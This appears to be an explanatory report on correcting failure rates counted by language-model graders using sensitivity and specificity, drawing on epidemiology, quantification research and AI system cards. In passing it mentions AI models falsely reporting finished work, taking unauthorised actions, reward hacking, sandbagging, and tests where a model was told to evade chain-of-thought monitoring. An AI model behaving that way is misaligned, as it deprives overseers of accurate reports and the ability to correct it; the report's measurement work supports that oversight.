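# Reusing a grader's sensitivity and specificity to correct failure rates on new models

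## What a grader measures and why its count is wrong

To measure how often a language model misbehaves, developers run it on many prompts and have an automated grader mark each output as a failure or not. The grader is usually another language model, and many papers call it a judge. A failure might be an answer that helps someone make a weapon, a false report of finished work, or an action the user never authorised. Developers often publish the share of outputs marked as failures as the model's failure rate.

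Graders miss some failures and flag some acceptable outputs, so the share of outputs they flag differs from the share that careful human readers would call failures. Given the rate of each kind of mistake, a simple formula can remove this difference. Epidemiologists have used it on screening tests since 1978.

Measuring a grader's mistakes requires human labels, which are slow and expensive to collect. One shortcut is to check the grader against people once, on the current model, and reuse the measured error rates for later models. Suppose a developer announces that its new model fails 2% of the time, after adjusting an automated grader's count with error rates measured on the previous model. The 2% is right only if the grader errs as often on the new model's outputs as it did on the old one's, which nobody has checked.

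### Published rates without error rates

A system card describes the tests a developer ran on a model before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September 2026, reports that 94.67% of the model's answers to harmful requests did not facilitate the harm when the model ran without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product places before the user's message). The other 5.33% were failures, compared with 3.66% for Claude Opus 5, the previous release. The figures come with margins of 0.73 points for the new model and 0.16 for Opus 5, but neither comes with a sensitivity or specificity. The margins presumably reflect variation between samples, so a larger test would shrink them but would not correct the errors of a grader that misreads answers.

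Anthropic says it made the grading of this test "deliberately conservative" to see a larger variety of possible failures, and that many of the flagged answers about illegal drugs actively discouraged use. This is a sensible choice for finding problems. But a careful human reader might not judge some of the answers counted in the 5.33% to be failures, and an outsider can't tell how many.

The definition of the measure leaves open whether a person or a model reads the answers. In its June card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote only that "we determine" whether an answer facilitated harm. A model very probably reads the answers, since the prompts cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. In its July card for Opus 5, Anthropic states that a Claude grader scores answers to political questions, including refusals. OpenAI also automates grading, and a copy of its *evaluations hub* describes an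 "autograder" that checks outputs for disallowed content.

In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI compares two models by how often they were flagged for serious misbehaviour. It simulated the use of its new model, Astra, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and counted about 53% fewer flags than for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags came from judging each model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The card's overview gives this comparison only as a ratio of flags, without estimating how many failures the judging missed on either model.

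The same overview reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI's evidence for this comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Several of its other alignment tests also favour Astra, so the drop in flags probably reflects some real improvement. But if the judge misses a larger share of Astra's failures than of Sol's, flags will fall further than failures do. We can't tell from the ratio alone how much of the drop is real improvement and how much is missed failures.

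### Four counts and the rates they give

To learn how a grader errs, a developer needs a calibration set, which is a set of outputs that each have a human label and a grader verdict. Each output falls into one of four cells, depending on its label and verdict. The table below shows the counts for an invented grader and an invented old model, which all later calculations also use. It has 10,000 outputs so that the counts are whole numbers, but real calibration sets are far smaller.

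| Old model | Human label: failure | Human label: acceptable | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grader flags | 450 | 190 | 640 |
| Grader does not flag | 50 | 9,310 | 9,360 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The true failure rate, π, is 500 in 10,000, or 5%. The flagged rate, p, is 640 in 10,000, or 6.4%. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of true failures that the grader flags, here 450 of 500, or 0.90. Specificity (Sp) is the share of acceptable outputs that it does not flag, here 9,310 of 9,500, or 0.98. Youden's J is Se + Sp − 1. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags failures and acceptable outputs at the same rate, so that its verdicts carry no information. In this example, J is 0.88.

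Se and Sp are each calculated from only one column of the table. A calibration set can therefore contain a much higher proportion of failures than ordinary use produces without distorting either one, as long as the grader's verdicts did not influence which outputs people labelled.

Random samples rarely contain equal numbers of failures and passes, which is much of why people are tempted to reuse old error rates. A random 1,000 outputs from the old model contain about 50 failures. Sensitivity is estimated from those 50 alone, so its standard error is about 0.04, roughly nine times that of specificity, which is estimated from the other 950 outputs. If the next model fails only 2% of the time, people have to label about 2,500 random outputs to find 50 failures, so checking the grader takes more labeling as models improve.

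In this report, "positive" always means failure, as a positive medical test means disease. Many papers on language-model graders score accuracy instead and make "correct" the positive class, which swaps sensitivity and specificity. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, and gives its sensitivity as 0.9 and its specificity as 0.7. With failure as the positive class, the same judge has Se = 0.7 and Sp = 0.9, and J is 0.6 under both conventions. Numbers from such papers are converted to the failure convention below.

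### From failures to flags

An output can end up with a flag in two ways. It may be a real failure that the grader catches, which happens to a share π·Se of all outputs. Or it may be acceptable and the grader flags it by mistake. Acceptable outputs make up 1 − π of the total, and the grader wrongly flags 1 − Sp of them. Adding the two gives the flagged rate:

p = π·Se + (1 − π)(1 − Sp)

For the old model, this is 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.045 + 0.019 = 0.064, the 6.4% in the table. Suppose a new model fails 2% of the time and Se and Sp stay the same. The grader flags 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.018 + 0.0196 = 0.0376, or 3.76% of outputs. A developer who published this raw rate would report nearly twice the true failure rate.

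Collecting the terms in π turns the equation into a straight line:

p = (1 − Sp) + J·π

Because of the first term, a model that never failed would still have 2% of its outputs flagged. The second term shrinks real differences between models, because each percentage point of true failure adds only 0.88 points of flags. Together they make relative improvement look smaller than it is. Between the two models, true failures fell by 60%, but flags fell by 41%.

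Real graders can have a much lower floor than this one. When Fable 5.1 ran with the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer product, the grader counted only 0.47% of its answers as harmful. That 0.47% includes false flags, so the grader's specificity on those answers must be about 99.5% or higher, unless the model fails far more often than anyone thinks. The figure doesn't limit sensitivity in the same way, because a grader that missed most of the failures could also have produced it.

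Whether the raw count is too high or too low depends on how often the model fails. Lee and colleagues derive the point at which the two kinds of error cancel. Expressed as a failure rate, it is π = (1 − Sp)/(2 − Se − Sp), which is 25% for their illustrative judge and about 17% for the grader in the running example. Below that rate, false flags outnumber misses and the model looks worse than it is, while above it the model looks better than it is. Safety evaluations that report failure rates of a few percent will often be below it, where most of the error comes from imperfect specificity, though an evaluation built from deliberately hard prompts can be above it.

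### The same grader, weaker flags

The grader in the example did not change between the two models. Its flags nonetheless became less reliable.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Old model | New model, same Se and Sp |
|---|---:|---:|
| True failures | 500 | 200 |
| Real failures among the flags | 450 | 180 |
| False flags | 190 | 196 |
| All flags | 640 | 376 |
| Share of flags that are real failures | 70.3% | 47.9% |
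| Agreement between grader and human labels | 97.6% | 97.8% |

The new model produces fewer failures for the grader to catch and slightly more acceptable outputs for it to flag by mistake. So the share of flags that are real failures (called positive predictive value in epidemiology and precision in machine learning) drops from about seven in ten to under half. This share depends on π as well as on the grader.

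Reading the flagged outputs is the human check that takes the least work, and developers do use it. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes Anthropic's account of a search for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance, in tests of dangerous capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded 1,000 transcripts, and a researcher followed up by hand on those that scored above a set level. Such a review can show how many flags are real, but not how many failures the grader missed, since nobody reads the transcripts it passed. The share of flags that are real also doesn't carry over to the next model. Someone who learned from the old model that 70.3% of flags are real, and multiplied the new model's 3.76% flag rate by that share, would report a failure rate of 2.64%. The true rate is 2%, even though the grader's sensitivity and specificity did not change.

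When failures are rare, high overall agreement with human labels is weak evidence of a grader's quality. In the last row of the table, agreement rises slightly, from 97.6% to 97.8%, even though the flags get worse. A grader that never flagged anything would agree with people on 98% of the new model's outputs, which is more than the real grader does.

### A new grader or a new model

Two different events can make old error rates out of date, and they call for different remedies.

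The first is a change of grader. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic changed the grader in an automated test of its safeguards against cyberattacks, replacing the model that detects reward hacking (satisfying the letter of a task by cheating) with a newer one. It reran the test, with several other changes, on Fable 5.1 and three earlier models. The rerun makes the four models' results comparable, but without human labels it can't show how often the new grader errs. A developer with a calibration set can find this out with little work by running the new grader on the old outputs, whose human labels are still valid, and counting the four cells again.

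Such changes are common enough that developers warn against comparing numbers across documents. OpenAI cautions that policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones. Anthropic's figures show how large the effect can be. Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a harmless rate of 98.51% on its consumer product in July and 99.54% in September, so its failure rate fell from 1.49% to 0.46%. Opus 5 stayed at 98.54% in both cards. Anthropic attributes differences from earlier cards to routine evaluation updates but doesn't explain this one.

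The second event is a change in the model under test, or in the prompts and safeguards around it. Rerunning the grader on old outputs does not help, because the human labels are for answers the new model never gave. The new model may fail in other ways, and those failures may be easier or harder for the grader to spot. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then continue into related operational detail. In one case it declined to name an injection dose but went on to describe how to make an injection safer. For Opus 5, the company found failures concentrated in requests that users presented as mockups, fiction or role-play. A grader could easily be better at spotting one of these kinds of failure than the other, and its sensitivity would then change with the mixture of failures even if the grader stayed the same.

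In some evaluations, each new model release changes both the outputs and the judge that grades them. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of software exploits, an agent judges whether a successful attack used the intended vulnerability. In Anthropic's cards for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1, that judge is the same model as the one under test. Running the new judge on old labelled attacks would measure its errors on those attacks only.

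A change of model is the harder case and the one that matters for reusing error rates. The 3.76% in the example came from assuming that Se and Sp were the same for both models. This assumption is weaker than what machine-learning researchers call label shift, in which failures become rarer or more common but look the same as before. A developer can't confirm this assumption from the new model's flags alone, because the grader would also flag 3.76% if the new model failed 4% of the time and sensitivity had fallen to 0.46.

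## The Rogan–Gladen correction, from 1978

The correction is named after the physician Walter Rogan and the biostatistician Beth Gladen, who described it in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). They wrote about mass screening, in which health workers give a fallible test to large numbers of people. Prevalence is the share of a population that has a disease, and it corresponds to a model's true failure rate. Rogan and Gladen discussed what a procedure must do to count as a test and several ways to judge how good a test is. They then showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of prevalence, and explained how to correct it.

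Researchers had studied the problem before Rogan and Gladen. Lee and colleagues cite 1954 work by Bross on the bias in raw counts. *Comparison of a Screening Test and a Reference Test in Epidemiologic Studies* (Buck and Gart, 1966) examined measures of agreement between two tests and how they relate to prevalence. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (Tasche, 2016) cites Buck and Gart as evidence that researchers have known since the 1960s that how common each class is can change between datasets. The formula may also predate 1978, since *Enhanced Inference for Finite Population Sampling-Based Prevalence Estimation with Misclassification Errors* (2023) lists a 1970 paper by Levy and Kass among those that discuss it.

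Gullen, Bearman and Johnson had a related formula for comparing disease rates in two populations, such as New York and Chicago. They noted that anyone who uses it unmodified assumes that each kind of error is equally common in both samples. A developer who reuses a grader's error rates makes the same assumption about the old model and the new one.

### Solving for the true rate

The equation p = (1 − Sp) + J·π gives the flagged rate for any true failure rate. The correction solves it for π. The first step is to subtract the share of outputs that the grader would flag even if the model never failed:

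p − (1 − Sp) = J·π

Dividing by J then undoes the shrinking of real differences:

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

For the old model in the running example, the corrected rate is (0.064 + 0.98 − 1)/0.88 = 0.044/0.88 = 0.05, or 5%. For the new model it is 0.0176/0.88 = 0.02, or 2%. Both answers are exact because the example assumes the right Se and Sp for both models and ignores sampling error. In machine learning, the same formula is called adjusted classify-and-count.

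If J is zero, the formula divides by zero. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the flagged rate then holds no information about the true rate. A grader that flags 30% of failures and also 30% of acceptable outputs flags 30% of everything, however often the model fails. Rogan and Gladen required a test to detect disease better than chance, so they would not have called such a procedure a test. A J slightly above zero is also a problem, because dividing by it magnifies every error in the flagged rate. An error of one percentage point in p becomes 1.1 points in the corrected rate at J = 0.88, but ten points at J = 0.1.

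A grader that never flags anything also has J = 0, since its sensitivity is 0 and its specificity is 1. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions for users, reports a case where a language-model judge flagged nothing, so the correction had no signal to rescale. The study concludes that only human data could bound the true rate in that case. When a weak judge does flag something, the correction can be very large. With a sensitivity of about 0.2, a flagged rate of 10% implies a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the specificity. These figures are illustrative, because the study assumed the specificities and calculated the sensitivity by counting defect patterns rather than single outputs.

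### Estimates below zero

The corrected rate is negative whenever the grader flags a smaller share of outputs than 1 − Sp. Chance alone can cause this. On a model that never fails, the grader in the example would flag 200 of every 10,000 outputs on average. In roughly half of all samples it would flag fewer, and each of those samples would give a negative failure rate. (A flagged rate above Se likewise gives a corrected rate above 100%, though this hardly comes up when failures are rare.)

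Researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a GPT-5.4 classifier that judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The classifier found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, so Se was 0.871 and Sp was 0.968. If the classifier marks fewer than 3.2% of pairs as similar, the study reports a corrected share of zero. But this cutoff is based on three mistakes in 94 pairs and has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so a corrected share of zero is weak evidence that the true share is near zero.

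A negative estimate can also mean that the error rates are wrong for the data. Suppose the example's grader flagged only 0.47% of 10,000 outputs, the share that Anthropic reported for Fable 5.1 with its consumer system prompt. The correction would give (0.0047 − 0.02)/0.88, or about −1.7%. With a specificity of 0.98, the grader should flag about 200 outputs even if none were failures. Chance can't plausibly explain a count as low as 47, so the grader's specificity on these outputs would have to be higher than 0.98. Reporting only the truncated estimate of zero would hide this problem.

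Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, suggest that in such cases it may be better not to correct at all until it is clear whether the error rates apply. They mention an Australian survey of a stomach bacterium that reported only raw rates; correcting them would have given negative prevalence in two age groups. Ausvet's online calculator, *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, likewise treats estimates below zero or above one as inconsistent with the error rates the user entered. A developer who truncates should therefore publish the negative number as well. An estimate between zero and one doesn't show that the error rates are right, since wrong rates can easily produce a plausible number.

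### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Even the right formula gives an uncertain answer, because p, Se and Sp all come from samples. Suppose the developer runs the grader on n outputs of the model under test, and the calibration set has m0 acceptable outputs and m1 failures. Rogan and Gladen's formula for the variance of the corrected rate, which Edwards and colleagues reproduce, is then:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + π²·Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J²

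Each term contains the ordinary variance of a proportion, such as Sp(1 − Sp)/m0, and a factor for how far an error in that proportion moves the corrected rate. A small error in specificity moves it by (1 − π)/J times the error's size, and a small error in sensitivity moves it by π/J times the error's size in the opposite direction. The formula squares these factors because variances are in squared units.

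In this example, the new model has a 2% failure rate. The developer grades 10,000 outputs and has a calibration set of 400 acceptable outputs and 100 failures.

| Source of uncertainty | Term in the brackets | Share of the variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flagged rate, from 10,000 outputs | 0.0000036 | 7% |
| Specificity, from 400 acceptable outputs | 0.0000471 | 92% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 failures | 0.0000004 | 1% |

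The terms add up to 0.000051. Dividing by J², which is 0.7744, and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.81 percentage points. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 3.6%, a wide range for a 2% failure rate. Treating Se and Sp as exactly known would give a standard error of only 0.22 points.

Sensitivity is less certain than specificity, with a standard error of 3 points against 0.7. Its uncertainty matters little here because an error in sensitivity affects only the 2% of outputs that fail, while an error in specificity affects the other 98%. On average, the grader wrongly flags 8 of the 400 acceptable calibration outputs, but it could easily have flagged 5, which would make the corrected rate 2.8%, or 11, which would make it 1.2%.

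Grading more outputs of the new model would barely help. Even with an unlimited number, the standard error would be 0.78 points. To halve the standard error, people would have to label about 2,100 acceptable outputs instead of 400. These are easy to find, since 98% of random outputs are acceptable.

Edwards and colleagues work through a medical case with much more uncertainty. In an East African health survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found that the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. This estimate depends heavily on the one false positive. It would have been 5.7% with no false positives and about −1% with two.

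### A better interval

The variance formula understates uncertainty when the grader makes no errors on the calibration set. If a grader flags none of 50 acceptable outputs, the estimated specificity is exactly 1, so Sp(1 − Sp) is zero and the formula includes no uncertainty about specificity. But a grader that wrongly flags 2% of acceptable outputs would pass all 50 more than a third of the time.

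Lang and Reiczigel proposed an interval in 2014 that avoids this, and Lee and colleagues adopt it for language-model judges. It adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set, so the adjusted specificity is (m0·Sp + 1)/(m0 + 2) and the adjusted sensitivity is (m1·Se + 1)/(m1 + 2). For a 95% interval, it also adds about two flagged and two unflagged outputs to the test sample (exactly z²/2 of each, where z = 1.96). The corrected rate and its variance then come from the adjusted values and the enlarged sample sizes. A last step shifts the centre of the interval by

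2z²·[π·Se(1 − Se)/m1 − (1 − π)·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0]

again with the adjusted values. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the shifted centre, cut off at 0 and 1. For the new model it runs from 0.05% to 3.4%, so the developer can only just rule out a model that never fails.

Flor and colleagues tested this interval on nearly a million simulated datasets. It contained the true prevalence close to the intended 95% of the time. Rogan and Gladen's interval fell well short of 95%, as did three older methods that treat Se and Sp as known. A Bayesian method did about as well as Lang and Reiczigel's. The Bayesian method starts with probability distributions for prevalence, Se and Sp and updates them with the data, and it can't give a negative estimate.

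The simulations drew prevalence evenly from 0% to 100% and both error rates from a wide range, so their results are less informative about tests where only a few outputs in a hundred fail. Cai, Ioannidis and colleagues (2023), who studied early Covid-19 surveys, warn that large-sample formulas and the conventional bootstrap (which recomputes the estimate on many resampled datasets) may not be valid when prevalence is low and specificity is uncertain. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses a bootstrap that redraws both error rates each time. This is much better than holding them fixed, but like the variance formula, it misses the uncertainty in specificity if the calibration set contains no false flags.

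### When the raw count is closer

The correction removes bias but adds variance, so it can make an estimate worse. In *A decision criterion for the application of the Rogan-Gladen estimator*, Greiner (2003) addressed when to use it. A natural measure for this decision is mean squared error, the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, which equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Correcting lowers this error only if it removes more squared bias than it adds variance.

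The correction clearly helps for the new model. The raw flagged rate is 1.76 points too high, while the corrected rate is typically off by about 0.8 points. With only 50 acceptable outputs in the calibration set, the corrected rate would typically be off by about 2.2 points, so the raw rate would be the better estimate. The two are about equally accurate with roughly 80 acceptable outputs. The raw rate is also more accurate near a true failure rate of 17%, where the grader's two kinds of error cancel out. The correction then has no bias to remove, and even with the larger calibration set it raises the typical error from about 0.4 points to 1.0. A developer can't tell from the raw rate alone that the errors cancel.

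Luan, Pan and colleagues (2005), in *Does it always help to adjust for misclassification of a binary outcome*, found the same trade-off in a related problem. They simulated a survey of farm injuries in which people sometimes misreported whether they had been hurt, and estimated how injury risk depended on age, sex and hours of work. With 1,000 people, correcting with the right error rates removed most of the bias but often gave a larger mean squared error than not correcting. With 3,687 people, the mean squared error with correction was only slightly larger.

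They also tried a correction with a single average specificity, although specificity in the simulation varied with who answered the survey and how much people worked. For most of the quantities they estimated, this gave larger biases than making no correction, and the larger sample didn't fix the problem. They used logistic regression, so the sizes of these biases don't carry over to a simple failure rate, but the correction clearly did harm because its error rates didn't fit the data.

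### Which outputs people label

All of this assumes that people chose the calibration outputs without regard to the grader's verdicts. They may be tempted to choose flagged outputs instead, because those are more likely to be failures. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors, too, usually confirm a diagnosis only for people who test positive.

Suppose reviewers read only the 640 outputs of the old model that the grader flagged. They find 450 failures, all of them flagged, so the grader's sensitivity appears to be 1. The grader also flagged every acceptable output they read, so its specificity appears to be 0, and the estimated J is 0.

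A developer is more likely to collect failures that the grader flagged in the past and add a random sample of ordinary outputs to measure specificity. This measures specificity correctly but still overstates sensitivity, because the collection leaves out the failures that the grader missed. If the grader catches 90% of failures, the new model's corrected rate would be 1.8% instead of the true rate of 2%. If it catches only half, the corrected rate would be about 1%, and the developer could not detect the error from the calibration set.

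Reviewers can still read a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the unflagged ones if they draw both at random and record the shares. Say they read all 640 flagged outputs and find 450 failures, then read a random tenth of the 9,360 unflagged outputs and find about 5. A plain count gives a sensitivity of 450/455, or 0.99. But each of those 5 stands for ten failures, so the correct sensitivity is 450/(450 + 50), or 0.90. The same weighting gives the right specificity. The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on those 5 failures, so it is less certain than 455 labelled failures would suggest.

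Careful sampling makes the grader's error rates right for the set of outputs sampled. To correct a different set, Edwards and colleagues require error rates that are "transportable" to it, and they consider the lack of suitable rates perhaps the largest barrier to using the method. Error rates from a random sample of the old model's outputs are suitable for correcting the old model's failure rate, but whether they are suitable for the new model depends on how it fails.

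## Adjusted counting and the label shift assumption, 2002 to 2019

Machine-learning researchers developed the same correction for classifiers, programs that sort items into classes. Classes are often more or less common in the data a classifier runs on than in the data it learned from, which makes its counts wrong. The researchers also worked out what has to stay the same for old error rates to fit new data. These results apply to a language-model grader because it is a classifier with two classes, failure and acceptable.

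### Counting positives

A company might want to know how many news articles about terrorism appear each month without caring which ones they are. Forman (2005), in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, argued that machine learning researchers had overlooked this task, which he called quantification. The obvious method is to run a classifier and count its positives, but a classifier trained on equal numbers of positives and negatives overcounts positives when they are rare and undercounts them when they are common.

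Forman's adjusted count splits the counted positives into real and false ones:

observed count = TPR × positives + FPR × (total − positives)

TPR, the true positive rate, is another name for sensitivity, and FPR, the false positive rate, is 1 − Sp. Dividing by the total turns the observed count into p and the number of positives into π, so this is the earlier equation for the flagged rate. Forman solved his version for the number of positives:

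positives = (observed count − FPR × total) / (TPR − FPR)

Dividing by the total again, and replacing TPR and FPR, gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

π = (p − (1 − Sp)) / (Se − (1 − Sp)) = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Forman tested the method on 21 text-classification tasks, with 10 to 200 training positives and test sets that were 5% to 95% positive. The plain count never converged on the true share of positives, however much training data the classifier had. The adjusted count did, but it needed enough positives. A third method finds the mix of known positives and known negatives whose classifier scores best match the scores on the new data. With 200 training positives, its average error was about two percentage points, and the adjusted count was competitive with it. With only 10, the third method was within about six points on average, and the adjusted count did much worse.

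Forman made test sets with a given share of positives by randomly removing positives or negatives from a fixed pool. The positives in every test set were therefore the same kind as in training, and only their share varied. He explicitly left out "class drift", in which the character of a class changes over time. But he also suggested that labels collected by hand for one dataset could be used to count next month's, and a class may well have drifted by then.

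### Three classes instead of two

In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) imagine a clinic whose software has for months diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays in about 0.1% of patients, then in January diagnoses it in 5%. To estimate the real rate, they use a version of the adjusted count that works for any number of classes. They learned only after submitting the paper that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of this method in the 1960s.

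Suppose the grader in the running example sorts outputs into refusals, safe answers and harmful answers, and only harmful answers count as failures. The old model produced 3,800 refusals, 5,700 safe answers and 500 harmful ones. The table shows how the grader labelled each class.

| Grader's verdict | True refusals | True safe answers | True harmful answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Refusal | 95% | 2% | 2% |
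| Safe answer | 4.5% | 95% | 8% |
| Harmful answer | 0.5% | 3% | 90% |

This is a confusion matrix, written as shares of each true class. It matches the earlier numbers, since the grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 190 outputs (19 refusals and 171 safe answers).

Now suppose the new model refuses much less often. The grader counts 1,874 refusals, 7,697 safe answers and 429 harmful answers among its 10,000 outputs. If R, S and H are the true numbers and the grader errs as before, then:

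0.95R + 0.02S + 0.02H = 1,874

0.045R + 0.95S + 0.08H = 7,697

0.005R + 0.03S + 0.90H = 429

The only solution is R = 1,800, S = 8,000 and H = 200, so the new model fails 2% of the time. In matrix form, the grader's counts equal the confusion matrix times the true counts, so multiplying the grader's counts by the inverse of the matrix gives the true counts. With two classes, the matrix has an inverse only if its determinant, Se·Sp − (1 − Se)(1 − Sp), is not zero. The determinant simplifies to Se + Sp − 1, which is Youden's J.

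The two-class correction would give the wrong failure rate for this model. With 4.29% of outputs flagged as harmful, it would estimate (0.0429 − 0.02)/0.88, or 2.6%. It uses the old specificity of 98%, which was an average of 99.5% on refusals and 97% on safe answers, but the new model produces many more safe answers. Treating refusals and safe answers as separate classes removes the error, provided that the grader's rates within each class stay the same.

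Lipton and colleagues also require that the labelled data contain every class that occurs in the new data. A kind of output that the old model never produced has no column in the matrix, so the method can't estimate how common it is. If the grader can't tell two classes apart, their columns are identical and the matrix has no inverse. In that case they suggest merging classes, or using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) calls the version that uses verdicts the hard confusion matrix approach and the version that uses probabilities the soft one.

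### Re-estimating the shares step by step

The confusion matrix was already the standard method in 2002, according to Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. They proposed an alternative for classifiers that give each item a probability. It starts by assuming that the failure rate is still the old one, π₀. Each output then has some probability g of being a failure. For any other failure rate π, Bayes' rule changes this probability to

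g′ = (π/π₀)·g / [(π/π₀)·g + ((1 − π)/(1 − π₀))·(1 − g)]

The average of g′ over all the new outputs is a better estimate of π. The procedure puts this estimate back into the formula, averages again, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. This is a case of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, in which each round makes the observed data more likely under the estimate.

A grader that only answers yes or no can still supply probabilities. On the old model, 70.3% of flagged outputs were failures, as were 0.53% of unflagged ones (50 of 9,360). The grader flags 3.76% of the new model's outputs, so averaging these probabilities over all its outputs gives 0.0376 × 0.703 + 0.9624 × 0.0053, or 3.16%. Later rounds of EM give 2.56%, 2.29% and 2.16%, and the estimate converges to 2%, the same as the Rogan–Gladen correction. With finer probabilities the two methods can differ, because EM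 also uses the classifier's confidence. Forman warned against stopping at the first average, because the probabilities depend on how common the classes were in the old data.

Saerens and colleagues compared the methods on artificial data. They trained a small neural network on two equally common classes and applied it to test sets in which one class made up 10% to 90% of the items. EM's estimate was closer to the true share at all nine settings. When the true share was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% and the confusion matrix method 18.1%. At 90%, they estimated 85.6% and 80.9%.

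The confusion matrix should have done better, because the simulation changed only the class shares. A likely reason is that Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on the same data they trained it on, where it would have made fewer mistakes than on new data. Using error rates that are too low makes the correction too small, which leaves estimates too close to 50%, as happened here. A developer who tunes a grader's instructions on the calibration set and then measures Se and Sp on it risks the same error.

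EM requires the probabilities to be reasonably accurate under the old conditions. A language model's stated confidence may not be accurate, so a developer would have to check it against human labels first.

### What label shift assumes

Both methods rest on label shift, which many papers call prior probability shift. Write x for an output and y for its class. Label shift means that, for every possible output and both classes,

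P_new(x | y) = P_old(x | y)

Only P(y), the share of each class, may change. Among failures, each output is as likely as before, and the same is true among acceptable outputs.

Lipton and colleagues prove that this keeps the classifier's error rates fixed. The argument is short. A grader sees only the output, so its sensitivity is an average over all the outputs that a failure might consist of:

Se = Σ P(flag | x) · P(x | failure)

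The first factor belongs to the grader, which has not changed. The second is what label shift holds fixed. Sensitivity therefore stays the same, and so does specificity, by the same sum over acceptable outputs. This is the assumption of constant error rates:

Se_new = Se_old and Sp_new = Sp_old

A grader's sensitivity and specificity can stay the same on a new model even when the label shift assumption is false. Suppose 80% of the old model's failures were open instructions for something harmful and 20% were harmful details hidden in a story, while the new model's failures are split evenly between the two. The assumption is false because the mix of failures has changed. But if the grader catches 90% of each kind, its sensitivity is 0.90 on both models and the correction is still right. If it catches 95% of the open instructions and 70% of the stories, its sensitivity falls from 0.90 on the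 old model to 0.825 on the new one.

Vaz, Izbicki and Stern (2018), in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift*, turned this gap into a weaker condition and a more general formula. Their ratio estimator accepts any score g that a grader assigns, including a number between 0 and 1:

π = (average g on the new outputs − average g on old acceptable outputs) / (average g on old failures − average g on old acceptable outputs)

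If g is 1 for a flag and 0 otherwise, its averages on the new model's outputs, old acceptable outputs and old failures are p, 1 − Sp and Se, and the formula is the Rogan–Gladen correction. If g is instead a score that averaged 0.80 on old failures and 0.05 on old acceptable outputs, and it averages 0.065 on the new model's outputs, the estimate is (0.065 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), which is again 2%.

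The estimator requires what Vaz and colleagues call weak prior shift, meaning that within each class the scores have the same distribution on old and new data. The outputs may change in any way that doesn't affect these distributions. For a yes-or-no grader, weak prior shift is equivalent to constant error rates. In experiments on five datasets, estimators based on probabilities beat those based on yes-or-no verdicts in nearly every setting, so a developer who has the grader's scores should probably keep them. Vaz and colleagues created label shift in these datasets by sampling each class separately, as Forman had done, so the experiments can't show how often weak prior shift holds in practice.

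### Which estimators are right under label shift

An estimator can do well in experiments and still give the wrong class share even with unlimited data. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) therefore proposed Fisher consistency as a minimum standard, which requires an estimator to return the true class share when applied to the whole population, with no sampling error.

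Tasche showed that, under label shift, adjusted classify-and-count and EM both recover the true share of positives given unlimited data. A third method, CDE-Iterate, repeatedly retrains a classifier and counts its positives. It had matched or beaten adjusted classify-and-count in earlier experiments, but Tasche found a case of label shift in which it converges to a wrong share even with unlimited data.

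Fisher consistency is always relative to a particular kind of change in the data. EM is also Fisher consistent under a somewhat wider condition, in which both classes may change as long as the ratio of each output's frequency among failures to its frequency among acceptable outputs stays the same. Adjusted classify-and-count can fail under this condition because such a change can alter Se and Sp. A Fisher consistent estimator is correct for the whole population, but its error in a sample can still be large when failures are few.

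### The opposite assumption

Under covariate shift, the counterpart of label shift, P(y | x) stays fixed and the mix of outputs changes. Lipton and colleagues illustrate the difference with a pneumonia predictor whose only input is whether a patient has a cough. In an epidemic, a larger share of coughing patients have pneumonia, so someone who assumed that P(pneumonia | cough) was fixed would underestimate the outbreak.

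Under covariate shift, the right estimate is the plain average of the old probabilities, provided they are accurate for each output. This is the first step of the EM procedure, and stopping there is no longer a mistake. For the yes-or-no grader, the matching assumption is that the share of real failures stays at 70.3% among flagged outputs and 0.53% among unflagged ones. The same flags then give a different failure rate:

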